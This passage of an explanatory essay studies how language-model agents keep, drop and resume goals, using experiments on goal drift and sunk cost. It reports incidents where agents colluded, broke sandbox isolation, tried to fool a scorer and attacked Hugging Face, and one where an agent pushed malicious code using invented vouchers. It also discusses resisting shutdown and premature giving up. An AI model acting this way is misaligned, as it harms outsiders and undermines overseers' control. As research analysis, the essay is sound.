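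More forceful instructions helped in a simpler version of the task, where the agent had one goal throughout and only had to resist messages urging another. With a plain prompt, drift through action reached 0.51 to 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the agent that the assigned goal was its "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift. The same emphasis did not prevent drift after a profit phase, because dropping a secondary goal requires an agent to change its recent behaviour, whereas it can resist outside pressure by repeating that behaviour.

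### Drift inherited from another agent

Models newer than the four in that experiment rarely drift under the same pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o mini and seven newer models or model versions on the same trading task. Over 30 quarters of messages urging another goal, only GPT-4o mini drifted, while the others showed at most minor fluctuations.

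The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini partway through the task, with the full record of its drift in their context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been steady on their own, continued the drift and generally made it worse. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently held to the assigned goal.

Handovers that involved a secondary goal were harder still. This time profit was the primary goal and low emissions the secondary one. GPT-4o mini worked through an instrumental phase of 16 or 32 quarters and ten more quarters after it should have switched to profit. A newer model then had ten quarters to put things right. Menon and colleagues measured drift at each point from the current investments:

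drift = ½ − ½ × (aligned − misaligned) / total

This score is 0 when all the money is in stocks that serve the primary goal, 1 when none is, and ½ for an even split. Unlike the earlier score, it lets an agent recover fully from a bad start. The table shows which models consistently reached 0. Its last column comes from a separate experiment, in which the experimenters rewrote a model's system prompt after 15 quarters to change its goal from profit to low emissions.

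| Model | Recovered after a 16-quarter phase | Recovered after a 32-quarter phase | Adopted a rewritten goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | No | No | No |
| Qwen3-235B | No | No | No |

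Most of the models that failed to recover had correctly identified the current goal. They put each new budget into profitable stocks but didn't sell the environmental stocks they had inherited. Claude 3.5 Haiku had similarly kept its own environmental stocks. An agent can therefore monitor its goals accurately and still fail to undo the results of pursuing an old one.

Wording may explain part of this. GPT-5-mini kept to its goal after a takeover under pressure only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks already held. With a vaguer prompt, leaving the old stocks alone could be a reasonable reading of the instructions. The setting also matters, since most models recovered from the same kind of handover in a simulated emergency room, where agents had to rank insured patients above uninsured ones. Menon and colleagues think this may be because sorting a queue involves fewer choices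 than managing a portfolio. They ran only ten simulations per trading experiment and five per emergency-room experiment, so small differences between models may not mean much.

Handovers are common because a scaffold may pass a long job from a cheap model to a stronger one, or from one session to the next. If the first agent has spent 40 minutes improving the collector, its successor receives a log full of those improvements. Passing on only the original request and the current files would remove this pattern, but it would also remove useful information about which fixes had failed. Researchers have also trained a separate agent to steer a drifting one back to its task, which is a form of monitoring.

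### The limits of a user's permission

Suppose that, while reading the collector's settings, the agent finds a colleague's password for a commercial price service. It logs in and downloads the prices. The goal of logging in passes the counterfactual test, because the agent would not have used the password if the prices had arrived by email. The report is accurate and on time, but the user never gave the agent permission to use someone else's account.

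Agents would be of little use if they needed a request for every secondary goal. A user who asks for a report implicitly allows ordinary steps toward it, such as reading files and fixing the user's own script, so the download wasn't wrong merely because nobody asked for it. How far this permission extends depends partly on what the user has said and partly on why the agent has its access. A password in a settings file lets the agent log in, but it is there for the colleague's use. The user also can't permit some things, such as breaking into the price service's servers.

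In two incidents in July 2026, agents went past such limits while pursuing an assigned task. In the larger one, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into test software and retrieve data as proof. The agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the episode for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

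Each agent was instructed to use one specified weakness in the test software and warned that any other approach would fail. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible to solve that way. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to join the attack.

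The agents apparently acted on a chain of secondary goals. They wanted a passing score. Within hours, they could produce the required data without solving their tasks, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They therefore set out to fool the scorer. To do that, they needed to know how it worked, and they hoped to find clues in records of other test runs held by Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as the full report, confirms that learning about the scorer was the most common motive in the agents' recorded reasoning. Some agents were instead looking for solutions to particular tasks, or for credentials and computing resources to share.

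OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The attack could not have helped the agents in the way they expected, but Ward and colleagues' main definition depends on what the agent believes, so learning about the scorer still counts as an instrumental goal.

The agents broke the rule about the specified weakness, then broke the intended isolation, and finally entered the systems of a company that had no part in the test. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. However, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, mentions an agent that judged the activity malicious and took no part.

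Some agents in the incident may also have put a secondary goal ahead of their primary one. They gathered information for the others by running experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks. An agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to do this unless it already expected to fail. Many of the volunteers were in roughly that position, because they had little budget left or thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway. According to an OpenAI researcher, the company had also trained its agents to cooperate in some settings. That training could have led them to treat requests from other agents as instructions.

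Claims about the agents' motives are based on about 1,300 transcripts, most of them so long that the investigators had other AI agents read them. The investigators warn that these AI readers made mistakes and may have described the reasoning too charitably. The direct quotations are more reliable, and they fit the claim that the agents were preoccupied with the scorer.

In the other incident, the user's permission was less clear. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked agents to find protected data in a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a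 public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI concludes that the agent did this to complete its assigned task. AISI had deliberately switched off some of the models' safety filters and given the agents internet access. OpenAI explains that this access was meant to let the agents download tools and to make their conditions closer to those of a human attacker. The prompt listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they weren't, but it didn't specify how they could use the internet. AISI admits it hadn't thought that models with alignment training needed instructions not to deceive people.

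This gap in the instructions didn't give the agent permission, because the task named its targets and people outside the test had not agreed to anything. But the gap does make this case weaker evidence of deliberate disobedience than the attack on Hugging Face, where agents discussed a rule at length and worked to get around it. AISI is also unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and how far it believed everything was simulated.

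Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior". Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, treats the deception as anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals that nobody programmed. That seems right, but it applies equally to repairing the collector. The AISI case differs because the agent was prepared to harm outsiders, which a definition of instrumental goals doesn't cover.

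### Why resisting drift doesn't prevent overreach

A drift score measures whether an agent is still working toward its assigned goal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly still trying to pass their tests, so they could have scored close to zero. The trading experiments couldn't have detected an agent pursuing its assigned goal by forbidden means, because every available trade was allowed. To detect this, the experimenters would have had to add a forbidden trade that served the assigned goal better than any permitted one.

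The figures from the report example show why commitment alone isn't enough. Let Π be all the policies open to the agent and Π_C the ones that respect its constraints. The agent's gain from ignoring the constraints is

gain = max over Π of E[U] − max over Π_C of E[U],

which is never negative. With the colleague's password, the agent gets current prices at no cost in time, so the report is worth 10. The best permitted policy is the repair, worth 8, so using the password gains 2. If the repair turns out to be impossible, the best permitted policy is to use last month's data, worth 6, and the gain rises to 4. A more committed agent is more likely to find the policy worth 10 and carry it out.

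A designer might try to discourage breaches by subtracting a penalty for each one. A penalty of 3 would work when the repair is possible, but not when it is impossible. If breaking a limit only incurs a penalty, the agent will break it when the task gets hard enough. If the designer instead rules out every policy that breaks the limit, the agent will stay within it however hard the task is, but may have to deliver a worse report or none.

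Both incidents partly fit this pattern. Many of the agents on ExploitGym had impossible tasks, and in some of AISI's runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules. Fixing the tasks would help, but AISI found that agents sometimes went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. Persistence also seems to matter. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI describes as "highly persistent".

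Drift resistance helps an agent keep to limits it would otherwise forget. Arike and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that begins within its permitted folders and gradually strays into forbidden ones. Repeating the limit in the agent's plan file could prevent that. A reminder would have done little for the agents on ExploitGym, which remembered the rule and spent days looking for ways around it.

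### Whether steadfast agents are harder to correct

Menon and colleagues point out that agents which resist drift may lack corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction from the people responsible for them. They also argue that agents' inability to keep a goal for long currently limits how much harm a deceptive agent could do, because it might lose track of a bad goal before it got far.

The theory of instrumental goals supports the worry about correction. Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It has to acquire beans, operate the machine, and stop anyone from switching it off before the coffee is ready. By their definition, the robot intends all three, because each is a step toward the coffee. Resisting the off switch is therefore fully subordinate to the primary goal, and a robot that holds more firmly to that goal has more reason to resist.

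In the trading task, emails from stakeholders and critical news articles pressure the agent to drift from its goal, and the agent must resist them to score well. But a legitimate correction may also arrive as a message. If the user writes at minute 30, "Leave the collector, last month's prices are fine", the agent should comply at once. An agent trained to disregard every message that conflicts with its current goal would keep repairing the collector.

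The experiments on inherited drift suggest that a model can hold to its goal and still be open to correction. GPT-5.1 resisted pressure, recovered from every handover in the trading task, and still adopted the new goal when the experimenters rewrote its system prompt. Drifting didn't make a model easy to correct, since Qwen3-235B readily took up another agent's drift but kept pursuing profit after the prompt had changed.

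It also matters who corrects the agent. In another test, the system prompt told the models to maximise profit, and a user message immediately after it told them to minimise emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini models and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly followed the user. If the system prompt comes from the person in charge, GPT-5.1's behaviour is what that person would want, but a user with a good reason to stop the agent might be unable to.

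None of these tests gave a model the means to prevent a correction, so they can't show whether a steadfast agent would try. Writing the possibility of correction into the primary goal could weaken its reason for trying. An agent told to deliver the report by three o'clock unless the user calls it off hasn't failed at its goal if the user stops it. It might still have a reason to keep the user from calling the report off, for example by not mentioning that the prices are out of date, so it would need a rule against that too.

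## Deciding when to abandon a secondary goal

If the user calls off the repair, the agent has no decision to make. Usually nobody calls it off, so the agent has to judge whether the collector is still worth its time. The calculation is simple, but estimating its inputs and knowing how often to repeat it are harder.

### The value of continuing

In the earlier calculation the repair was certain to work. Suppose now that it might fail. A successful report is worth 100 points. It succeeds with probability 0.9 if the agent repairs the collector and 0.6 if it uses the old dataset. If the repair fails and time runs out, there is no report and the agent gets nothing. If q is the chance that the repair works in time, then

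value of continuing = q × 0.9 × 100 = 90q

value of switching = 0.6 × 100 = 60.

Continuing and switching to the old dataset have equal value at q = 2/3, so the agent should switch when q falls below that. It should continue at q = 0.8, where continuing is worth 72, but switch at q = 0.4, where continuing is worth only 36.

An agent should ignore the time it has already spent when it decides whether to continue. If it has worked on the collector for 20 minutes, it should make the same choice as an agent that has just taken over the job with the same q and the same time left. Counting those 20 minutes is the sunk-cost fallacy. In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, a review of research on human commitment, Holton, Niv and O'Reilly give the standard explanation that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains, so they persist to recover what they have lost.

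Past attempts still matter as evidence. Suppose the agent starts out 80% sure that the fault is one it can fix, and each attempt on a fixable fault works half the time. After two failed attempts, the chance that the fault is fixable is

(0.8 × 0.5²) / (0.8 × 0.5² + 0.2) = 0.5.

Even with unlimited time for further attempts, q could be no higher than 0.5, so the agent should switch.

Another agent might fix the same fault easily, so q depends partly on the agent's own ability, and estimating it requires metacognitive monitoring. An error in the estimate does harm only if it puts the agent on the wrong side of 2/3. If q is really 0.4, an agent that believes it is 0.6 will still switch, as it should, but one that believes it is 0.8 will continue and lose 24 points on average.

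The formula also assumes that continuing means using up the hour. The agent may instead be able to try for ten more minutes and then fall back on the old dataset. If r is the chance that those ten minutes are enough, and v is the value of switching afterwards, the attempt is worth 90r + (1 − r)v. With r = 0.3 and v still at 60, the attempt is worth 69, more than the 60 from switching at once. If the delay leaves so little time for writing that v drops to 45, the attempt is worth 58.5 and the agent should switch now. The threshold of 2/3 therefore applies at the last moment when the agent can still switch. Before that, a short attempt can be worth making with a much lower chance of success.

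### What a check is worth

The agent could also find out more before it decides. Suppose a check would tell it for certain whether the repair is possible. At q = 0.8, there is an 80% chance that the answer is yes and the agent continues, for 90 points, and a 20% chance that the answer is no and it switches, for 60:

0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84.

Without the check, the best choice has an expected value of 72, so the check is worth up to 12 points. It is also worth 12 points at q = 0.4, where it raises the expected value from 60 to 72. Its value peaks at 20 points when q is 2/3, where the agent is least sure what to do, and falls to zero as q approaches 0 or 1.

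Russell and Wefald (1991), in *Principles of Metareasoning*, generalise this by treating a computation as an action with costs and benefits of its own:

value of computation = E[value of the best action afterwards] − value of the best action now − cost of the time used.

If the perfect check takes five minutes and the delay reduces the report's value by 5 points, the agent gains a net 7 points by checking. If the delay reduces it by 15 points, the agent should continue the repair without checking.

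Most checks are imperfect. A quick test might pass 90% of the time when the collector is repairable and 30% of the time when it isn't. A failed test then lowers q, the chance that the collector is repairable, from 0.8 to 0.36, so the agent switches. Deciding this way yields 78 points on average, which makes the test worth 6 points. A weaker test, which passes 60% of the time when the collector is repairable and 50% when it isn't, is worth nothing because a failure lowers q only to 0.76 and the agent continues whatever the result.

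An agent can't work out the value of every possible series of checks, because that would also take too long. Russell and Wefald suggest evaluating each computation as if the agent would act immediately afterwards. This shortcut can undervalue weak tests. Four failures in a row on the weaker test would lower q to 0.62, below the threshold, but an agent that considered one test at a time would never run the first.

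Real agents can miss much more obvious opportunities. *AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of language-model agents that runs research projects. When the system submitted a job expected to take five hours, it waited the full five hours before checking on it, even if the code had crashed after five seconds. Checking after five minutes would have taken almost no effort, and, as the paper points out, most experiments that fail do so early. The paper doesn't report how often the system waited on a crashed job.

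### Why interrupting can't hurt, under ideal conditions

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs*, proved a general result about stopping a course of action partway. They call an extended course of action an "option" and define it by the states in which the agent can start it, a policy for choosing actions while it lasts, and a condition for ending it. For example, repairing the collector is an option that ends when the collector works.

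The agent also has a policy μ for choosing among options. Let Q(s, o) be the expected return if the agent is in state s, follows option o to its normal end, and then chooses by μ. Let V(s) be the expected return if it instead chooses again by μ right away. Suppose the agent interrupts o whenever

Q(s, o) < V(s)

and otherwise behaves as before. Sutton, Precup and Singh prove that its expected return is then at least as high from every state, and strictly higher from any state where there is some chance that an interruption will follow.

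To see why, suppose the agent may interrupt only once. Nothing changes until that moment, and from then on the agent expects V(s) instead of the smaller Q(s, o), so it gains. The same reasoning applies to each further interruption, which can only add to the gain. In the example, if q has dropped to 0.4 by minute 20, then Q is 36 and V is 60, so the agent gains 24 points by interrupting. One of the paper's illustrations is a robot that heads for one landmark after another. By interrupting, it can turn toward the next landmark before reaching the current one and so cut the corner.

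The proof assumes that the world is a Markov decision process, in which the current state contains all the information relevant to what happens next. It also assumes that the agent knows the true values of Q and V and can compare them without using any time. The theorem guarantees only an improvement on the agent's existing policy, μ, which may be poor. If μ would choose the repair again at minute 20, then V equals Q and the agent won't interrupt, however good the old dataset is.

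A language-model agent has to estimate its chances of success, and doing so uses time and context, so it meets neither of the conditions about Q and V.

### The cost of constant reconsideration

Errors in those estimates accumulate. Suppose q is 0.8, but each time the agent reconsiders, there is a 5% chance that it mistakenly puts q below 2/3 and switches for good. If it reconsiders 20 times and the errors are independent, the chance that it abandons the repair is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Each time it abandons the repair, it gives up 12 points. An agent that decided once and stuck to its decision would do better, and would also spend less time deliberating.

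In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that people settle some questions in advance by forming intentions, because their time and powers of reasoning are limited. A settled intention gives them something to plan around, lets other people rely on them, and leaves them less to consider by ruling out conflicting options. According to Holton and colleagues, philosophers make the idea of a settled intention precise by saying that reopening one takes more contrary evidence than forming it would have required.

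An agent could follow this rule by starting a repair when its estimate of q is above 2/3 and stopping only when that estimate falls below 0.6. If the true q is between 0.6 and 2/3, the agent loses at most 6 points by persisting. In return, small errors in its estimates are less likely to make it drop a good repair.

Holton and colleagues give other reasons why stubbornness can be useful. Switching between tasks takes mental effort, and commitment protects a long-term goal from passing temptations. Both reasons plausibly apply to language-model agents, which must read new material when they change tasks and can be distracted by an irrelevant message. Holton and colleagues also propose that goals motivate people when rewards are distant, as when a child becomes absorbed in stacking blocks. It is much less clear what this would correspond to in a language model.

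According to the review, an agent can also stay flexible with less computation by comparing its current goal with a stored threshold instead of re-evaluating every alternative. Animals seem to do this when they leave a patch of food because it yields less than the long-run average. In the example, the agent would remember 2/3 and check only whether q had fallen below it. But the threshold depends on the value of the alternative. If a colleague emails the current prices, switching is worth 90 points instead of 60, the threshold rises to 1, and the agent should stop at once. An agent that monitored only the repair would miss this. Similarly, people respond less to a rise in the value of another goal than to an equal drop in the value of their current one.

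### Rules for keeping and dropping a goal

Computer scientists turned Bratman's ideas into rules that a program could follow. In *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) defined p as an agent's persistent goal if the agent believes p is false, wants p to become true, and will keep the goal until it believes that p is true or can never be true. They also defined a version that the agent holds for a reason and may drop once it no longer believes that the reason holds. This version suits secondary goals such as getting the collector to work, which the agent wants only as long as the report needs the collector.

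*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) distinguishes three kinds of commitment. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also drops the intention when it no longer believes success is possible. An open-minded agent keeps the intention only while the outcome is still one of its goals, and it can't have goals it believes impossible. The agent repairing the collector would respond to new beliefs as follows.

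| New belief | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The collector works | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| The repair is impossible | Continues | Stops | Stops |
| A colleague has emailed the prices | Continues | Continues | Stops if it drops the goal |
| The chance of repair is 0.4 | Continues | Continues | Stops if it drops the goal |

None of these rules refers to how likely success is. A single-minded agent would continue at q = 0.01, since success is still possible. An open-minded agent can stop at q = 0.4, but the definition doesn't specify when it should change its goals, which the expected-value calculation does.

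de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, built the first row of the table into a programming language called GOAL. A GOAL agent has a set of beliefs and a set of goals, and no goal may follow from the beliefs. As soon as the agent adds "the collector works" to its beliefs, the matching goal disappears. To drop a goal for any other reason, it has to take a separate "drop" action. The automatic rule depends on what the agent believes, so an agent that wrongly thinks it has fixed the collector will lose the goal too.

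An architecture can also handle the email automatically. *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (Wray and Laird, 2003) describes agents that record the assertions that led to each subtask. If one of those assertions no longer holds, the architecture deletes the subtask and everything stored with it. For the repair, one such assertion would be "no current prices are available". When the email arrives, that assertion no longer holds, so the architecture deletes the repair without needing a rule written for emails.

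This works only if the agent keeps the assertions up to date. Wray and Laird give the example of simulated fighter pilots, who choose a defensive attack when enemy planes outnumber friendly ones. A pilot counts the planes and stores the result. If an enemy plane then flees, leaving the numbers equal, the pilot should go on the offensive, but the old count may stay in memory, so the pilot continues the defensive attack. An agent's early judgement that it could fix the collector in ten minutes could become outdated in the same way.

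### Bold and cautious agents

How often an agent should reconsider depends on how fast its situation changes. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) tested this in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and disappear. The agent scores by reaching a hole before it disappears, and the world keeps changing while the agent plans its route. The paper compared bold agents, which carry out a whole plan before making another, with cautious agents, which reconsider after every step.

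Bold agents scored better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones spent much of their time rethinking plans that were still good. When it changed quickly, cautious agents did better, because bold ones kept heading for holes that had disappeared. Planning time also mattered. If planning takes no time, a cautious agent loses nothing by reconsidering, which agrees with the interruption theorem.

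Kinny and Georgeff also tried agents that reconsidered in response to particular events, such as the disappearance of the hole they were heading for. These did better than agents that ignored such events. A similar policy would suit the electricity report. The old dataset won't change within the hour, so the agent has little reason to re-examine it after every command. News about the repair comes mainly when a fix fails, and news about its purpose comes mainly in messages. The agent could reconsider at those points and otherwise get on with the work. (Some scaffolds give this decision to a separate component.)

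### How long models persist

Molinaro and colleagues, who used the potion game to study which goals models choose, also tested how readily models give a goal up. They adapted a game that other researchers designed to study commitment in people. The player fills fishing nets with crabs, octopuses or fish, and each net can hold only one kind of animal. On each turn, the game offers some number of each kind, and the player chooses one kind to add to the net. Switching to a different kind empties the net first. Each full net earns a point. The numbers on offer change gradually and sometimes jump, so a player can often earn more points by emptying a half-full net and switching.

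A half-full net leaves the player with less to do, so the progress in it is not a sunk cost. The analysis therefore uses a model that searches through possible future choices and calculates how much the player would gain by abandoning the current animal. The indifference point is the gain at which a player is equally likely to stay or switch. It is 0 for an optimal player, positive for one that stays too long and negative for one that switches too soon.

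Molinaro and colleagues ran each model 40 times, with these average results.

| | Indifference point | Nets filled | Chose the best alternative when switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Too few switches to calculate | Not reported | Too few switches to calculate |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
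| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |

People stuck with a goal too long, and so did every model except Centaur. Claude persisted the most, switching in only 10 of its 40 runs and never more than once in a run. Its favourite in the potion game had always been first on the list, but this game shuffled the order every turn, so Claude was sticking to the animal itself rather than its position. GPT-5 also persisted more than people did, and it filled fewer nets. Gemini and Qwen did not differ measurably from people in how long they persisted, but Qwen filled fewer nets, apparently because it made worse choices when it switched.

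An agent therefore needs two skills: knowing when to abandon a goal and knowing what to pursue instead. Behavior in one game can also be a poor guide to behavior in another. Qwen stuck to one potion about as firmly as Claude and GPT-5 did, but it left a net about as readily as people do.

The indifference point doesn't explain why a model persists. The model may be treating its progress as too valuable to lose, or it may just be repeating its last choice, as models seemed to do in the trading experiments. Holton and colleagues describe a study in which adults and children stuck with a goal they had chosen even after learning that it would cost more, although they hadn't yet invested anything in it. So even in people, persistence is not always a response to sunk costs.

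Molinaro and colleagues also caution that Gemini may have matched people in the fishing game because it had trained on the human data, which were public. All five models are now old, so the results are stronger evidence of wide differences between models than of how a current model would behave.

### Sunk cost in search agents

A more recent experiment is closer to the repair example, because its agents take over work that has made no progress. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave models questions about invented people and organisations, along with a small collection of documents to search. One question asks which organisation was founded by the curator of an event called the Norwick Trials. Four documents lead to the answer through the delegation the curator belonged to. Another trail leads from the organising committee to a company unrelated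 to the answer.

Before each run, the experimenters filled the agent's history with ten searches along the wrong trail, written as if the agent had made them. The agent could then make 12 calls of its own to search and open documents. The experimenters counted it as having switched strategy if at least one of its searches returned mostly documents from the right trail.

A long history might make an agent less flexible whatever it contains. To test for this, the experimenters also gave agents a neutral history of ten searches, with the same structure and nearly the same length, built from documents that were irrelevant to both trails. If p₀, p_N and p_D are the rates of switching after no history, the neutral history and the dead-end history, then

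p₀ − p_D = (p₀ − p_N) + (p_N − p_D).

The first bracket measures the effect of having any history, and the second measures the added effect of the dead end. With no history, every model found the right trail in every run. The table shows the rates after each kind of history, rounded to whole percentages, and the drop between them in percentage points. The last column comes from a separate test, described below.

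| Model | Switched after neutral history | Switched after dead end | Drop due to dead end | Switched after own dead end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 93% | 6.7 | 49% of 76 runs |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 93% | 7.5 | 79% of 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92% | 8.0 | 78% of 125 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 85% | 15.0 | 85% of 199 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Not run | Not run | Not run | 81% of 93 |
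| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 96% | 3.6 | 81% of 117 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95% | 5.0 | 85% of 117 |
| Qwen3-Next | 87% | 24% | 63.5 | 96% of 25 |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 83% | 17.4 | 79% of 48 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.0 | 99% of 166 |

The dead end reduced switching in eight of the nine models tested, while the neutral history affected only Qwen3-Next, so the length of the history alone can't explain the result. The effect was modest for most models, and more capable models weren't always less susceptible. For example, Claude Opus 5 stayed on the wrong trail about twice as often as the smaller Haiku 4.5. Fable 5 is missing from this part because its safety filter rejected the invented histories.

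It is less clear that the effect is sunk cost. If agents were reluctant to waste their own effort, they should give up someone else's dead end more readily than their own. Xiao and Yu tested this by describing identical work as either the agent's or a previous assistant's, and found no reliable difference for any model. Qwen3-Next even seemed to switch less when the work was someone else's, though that result could be chance. The dead-end history also contained names that seemed connected to the question, while the names in the neutral history were unrelated to it. In Xiao and Yu's example, the history ends with a request to continue "from where you left off", which an agent could reasonably take as an instruction to keep pursuing the same lead. Following up a lead is a simpler explanation than reluctance to waste effort.

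The last column of the table comes from an exploratory test with no invented history, in which the search tool steered the agent's first five searches toward the wrong trail and later searches worked normally. In runs that reached a normal search, most models found the right trail about 80% of the time or more, but many runs ended before that point. Qwen3-Next reached a normal search in only 25 of 200 runs, so its 96% is weak evidence of how it would have behaved in the rest. Some runs may have ended early because the agent settled for an answer too soon, and others because it used up its calls opening documents.

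### Agents that give up too early

The opposite failure, stopping too early, is easier to find in anecdotes than in experiments. Sun and colleagues report that when a first experiment gave a negative result, their research system would often conclude that the idea was infeasible and stop. In their experience, a first experiment hardly ever works, and the cause is more likely to be a bug than a bad idea. Sometimes the system said it was waiting for a human decision when it had everything it needed to continue, which wasted a night of computing time. At other times it declared a project ready to write up before the key experiments were finished.

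Sun and colleagues attribute these failures to a lack of motivation, but a poor estimate of q would produce the same behaviour. Suppose again that an agent is initially 80% sure a problem is solvable and its first attempt fails. If it expects first attempts at solvable problems to work 90% of the time, its confidence should fall to 29%, and in the running example it would switch. If it expects them to work only 10% of the time, its confidence should fall only to 78%, and it could go on. Both updates are correct given the agent's estimate of q, so an agent that gives up too early may just be overestimating q.

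These reports are weak evidence that models in general give up too soon. Sun and colleagues developed their list of failures over thousands of iterations in more than ten fields, but they don't say how many projects the system abandoned or how often it was right to do so. They had no comparison group of human researchers. They also classify premature abandonment inconsistently. In one table it is visible and can be corrected by having a second agent review the work, but in another it is among the failures that the system can neither see nor fix. The same system also sometimes persisted too long, training with the same method round after round until a person ordered it to try something else.

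Some agents stop too early because they think they have finished. Sun and colleagues cite DeployBench, another team's benchmark, in which 97 of 154 failures came from agents that stopped after checking their work against an easier target than the task required. In the running example, the agent would check that the collector starts but not that it returns any prices. Such an agent drops its goal because it believes the goal is met, as a GOAL agent would, and not because it has lost patience.

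The fishing game is the only measured case of switching too soon. Centaur's indifference point was below zero, and it filled about half as many nets as people did. But it also often gave answers that weren't among the choices, so it may have switched erratically rather than given up easily.

To find out whether a model stops too early or too late, an experimenter could give it repairs with known probabilities of success and a fallback of known value, then see at what probability it switches to the fallback. With the values in the running example, a model that keeps trying until q falls to 0.5 stops too late, and one that switches at 0.9 stops too early. Telling the model the probability in some runs and having it estimate the probability in others would distinguish a bad stopping rule from a bad estimate of its own chances. Varying the minutes already spent, while holding the probability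 and the remaining time fixed, would directly measure the effect of sunk cost.

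## Suspending a goal and resuming it after an interruption

An agent that suspends a goal instead of abandoning it has to keep track of the goal while working on something else, and some of what it knew may be out of date by the time it returns. An agent may suspend a goal even when nothing outside interrupts it, because its secondary goals can interfere with each other.

### The Sussman anomaly

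Gerald Sussman described a simple case in his PhD research in the 1970s. Two blocks, A and B, stand on a table, and a third, C, sits on A. The agent has to build a tower with A on B and B on C. It can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of that block.

The primary goal of building the tower divides naturally into the secondary goals "A is on B" and "B is on C". Suppose the agent tries to finish one before starting the other.

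If the agent starts with the goal "A is on B", it moves C to the table to free A, then puts A on B. But then it can't put B on C without taking A off again.

If the agent starts with the goal "B is on C", it needs only one move, since nothing is on top of either block. But C is still on A, so A is now at the bottom of a stack of three. To free A, the agent has to take B back off C.

Three moves are enough if the agent switches between the goals:

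1. Move C to the table (for "A is on B").
2. Move B onto C (for "B is on C").
3. Move A onto B (for "A is on B").

After the first move, the agent could put A on B immediately, but it has to suspend that goal, put B on C, and then resume it.

A planner can find this order in advance by reasoning backward from both goals together. The last move can't be B onto C, because A should already be on B by then, and the agent can't move a block with another on top. The last move must therefore be A onto B, which requires

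G′ = {B on C, A clear, B clear}.

Moving B onto C achieves the first of these conditions and leaves

G″ = {A clear, B clear, C clear}.

Only "A clear" is false at the start, so the planner first moves C to the table. Its single plan has three steps, and it has no goal to suspend. An agent that works on one goal at a time has to notice the conflict while it works.

The same thing could happen with the electricity report. Suppose the agent finds that it must restart the computer to finish repairing the collector, but a restart would erase its unsaved draft. It has to suspend the repair, save the draft and then resume. The agent chooses to do this without being told, but it only needs to know about computers and drafts to see the problem, so choosing to suspend a goal isn't always a sign of metacognition.

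### What an agent needs in order to resume

Suppose the agent suspends the repair at minute 20 to draft the background section. To resume sensibly, it needs:

- **A record of the goal and the work so far.** For example, "Repair suspended, library still missing, versions 2 and 3 don't work."
- **A condition for returning.** This might be "when the background section is done, or at minute 35 at the latest".
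- **A check that the goal still matters.** If a colleague has emailed the prices, it doesn't.
- **A check of what has changed.** Somebody may have edited the collector's code. There is also less time left, so the rule for abandoning a goal may give a different answer than it did at minute 20.

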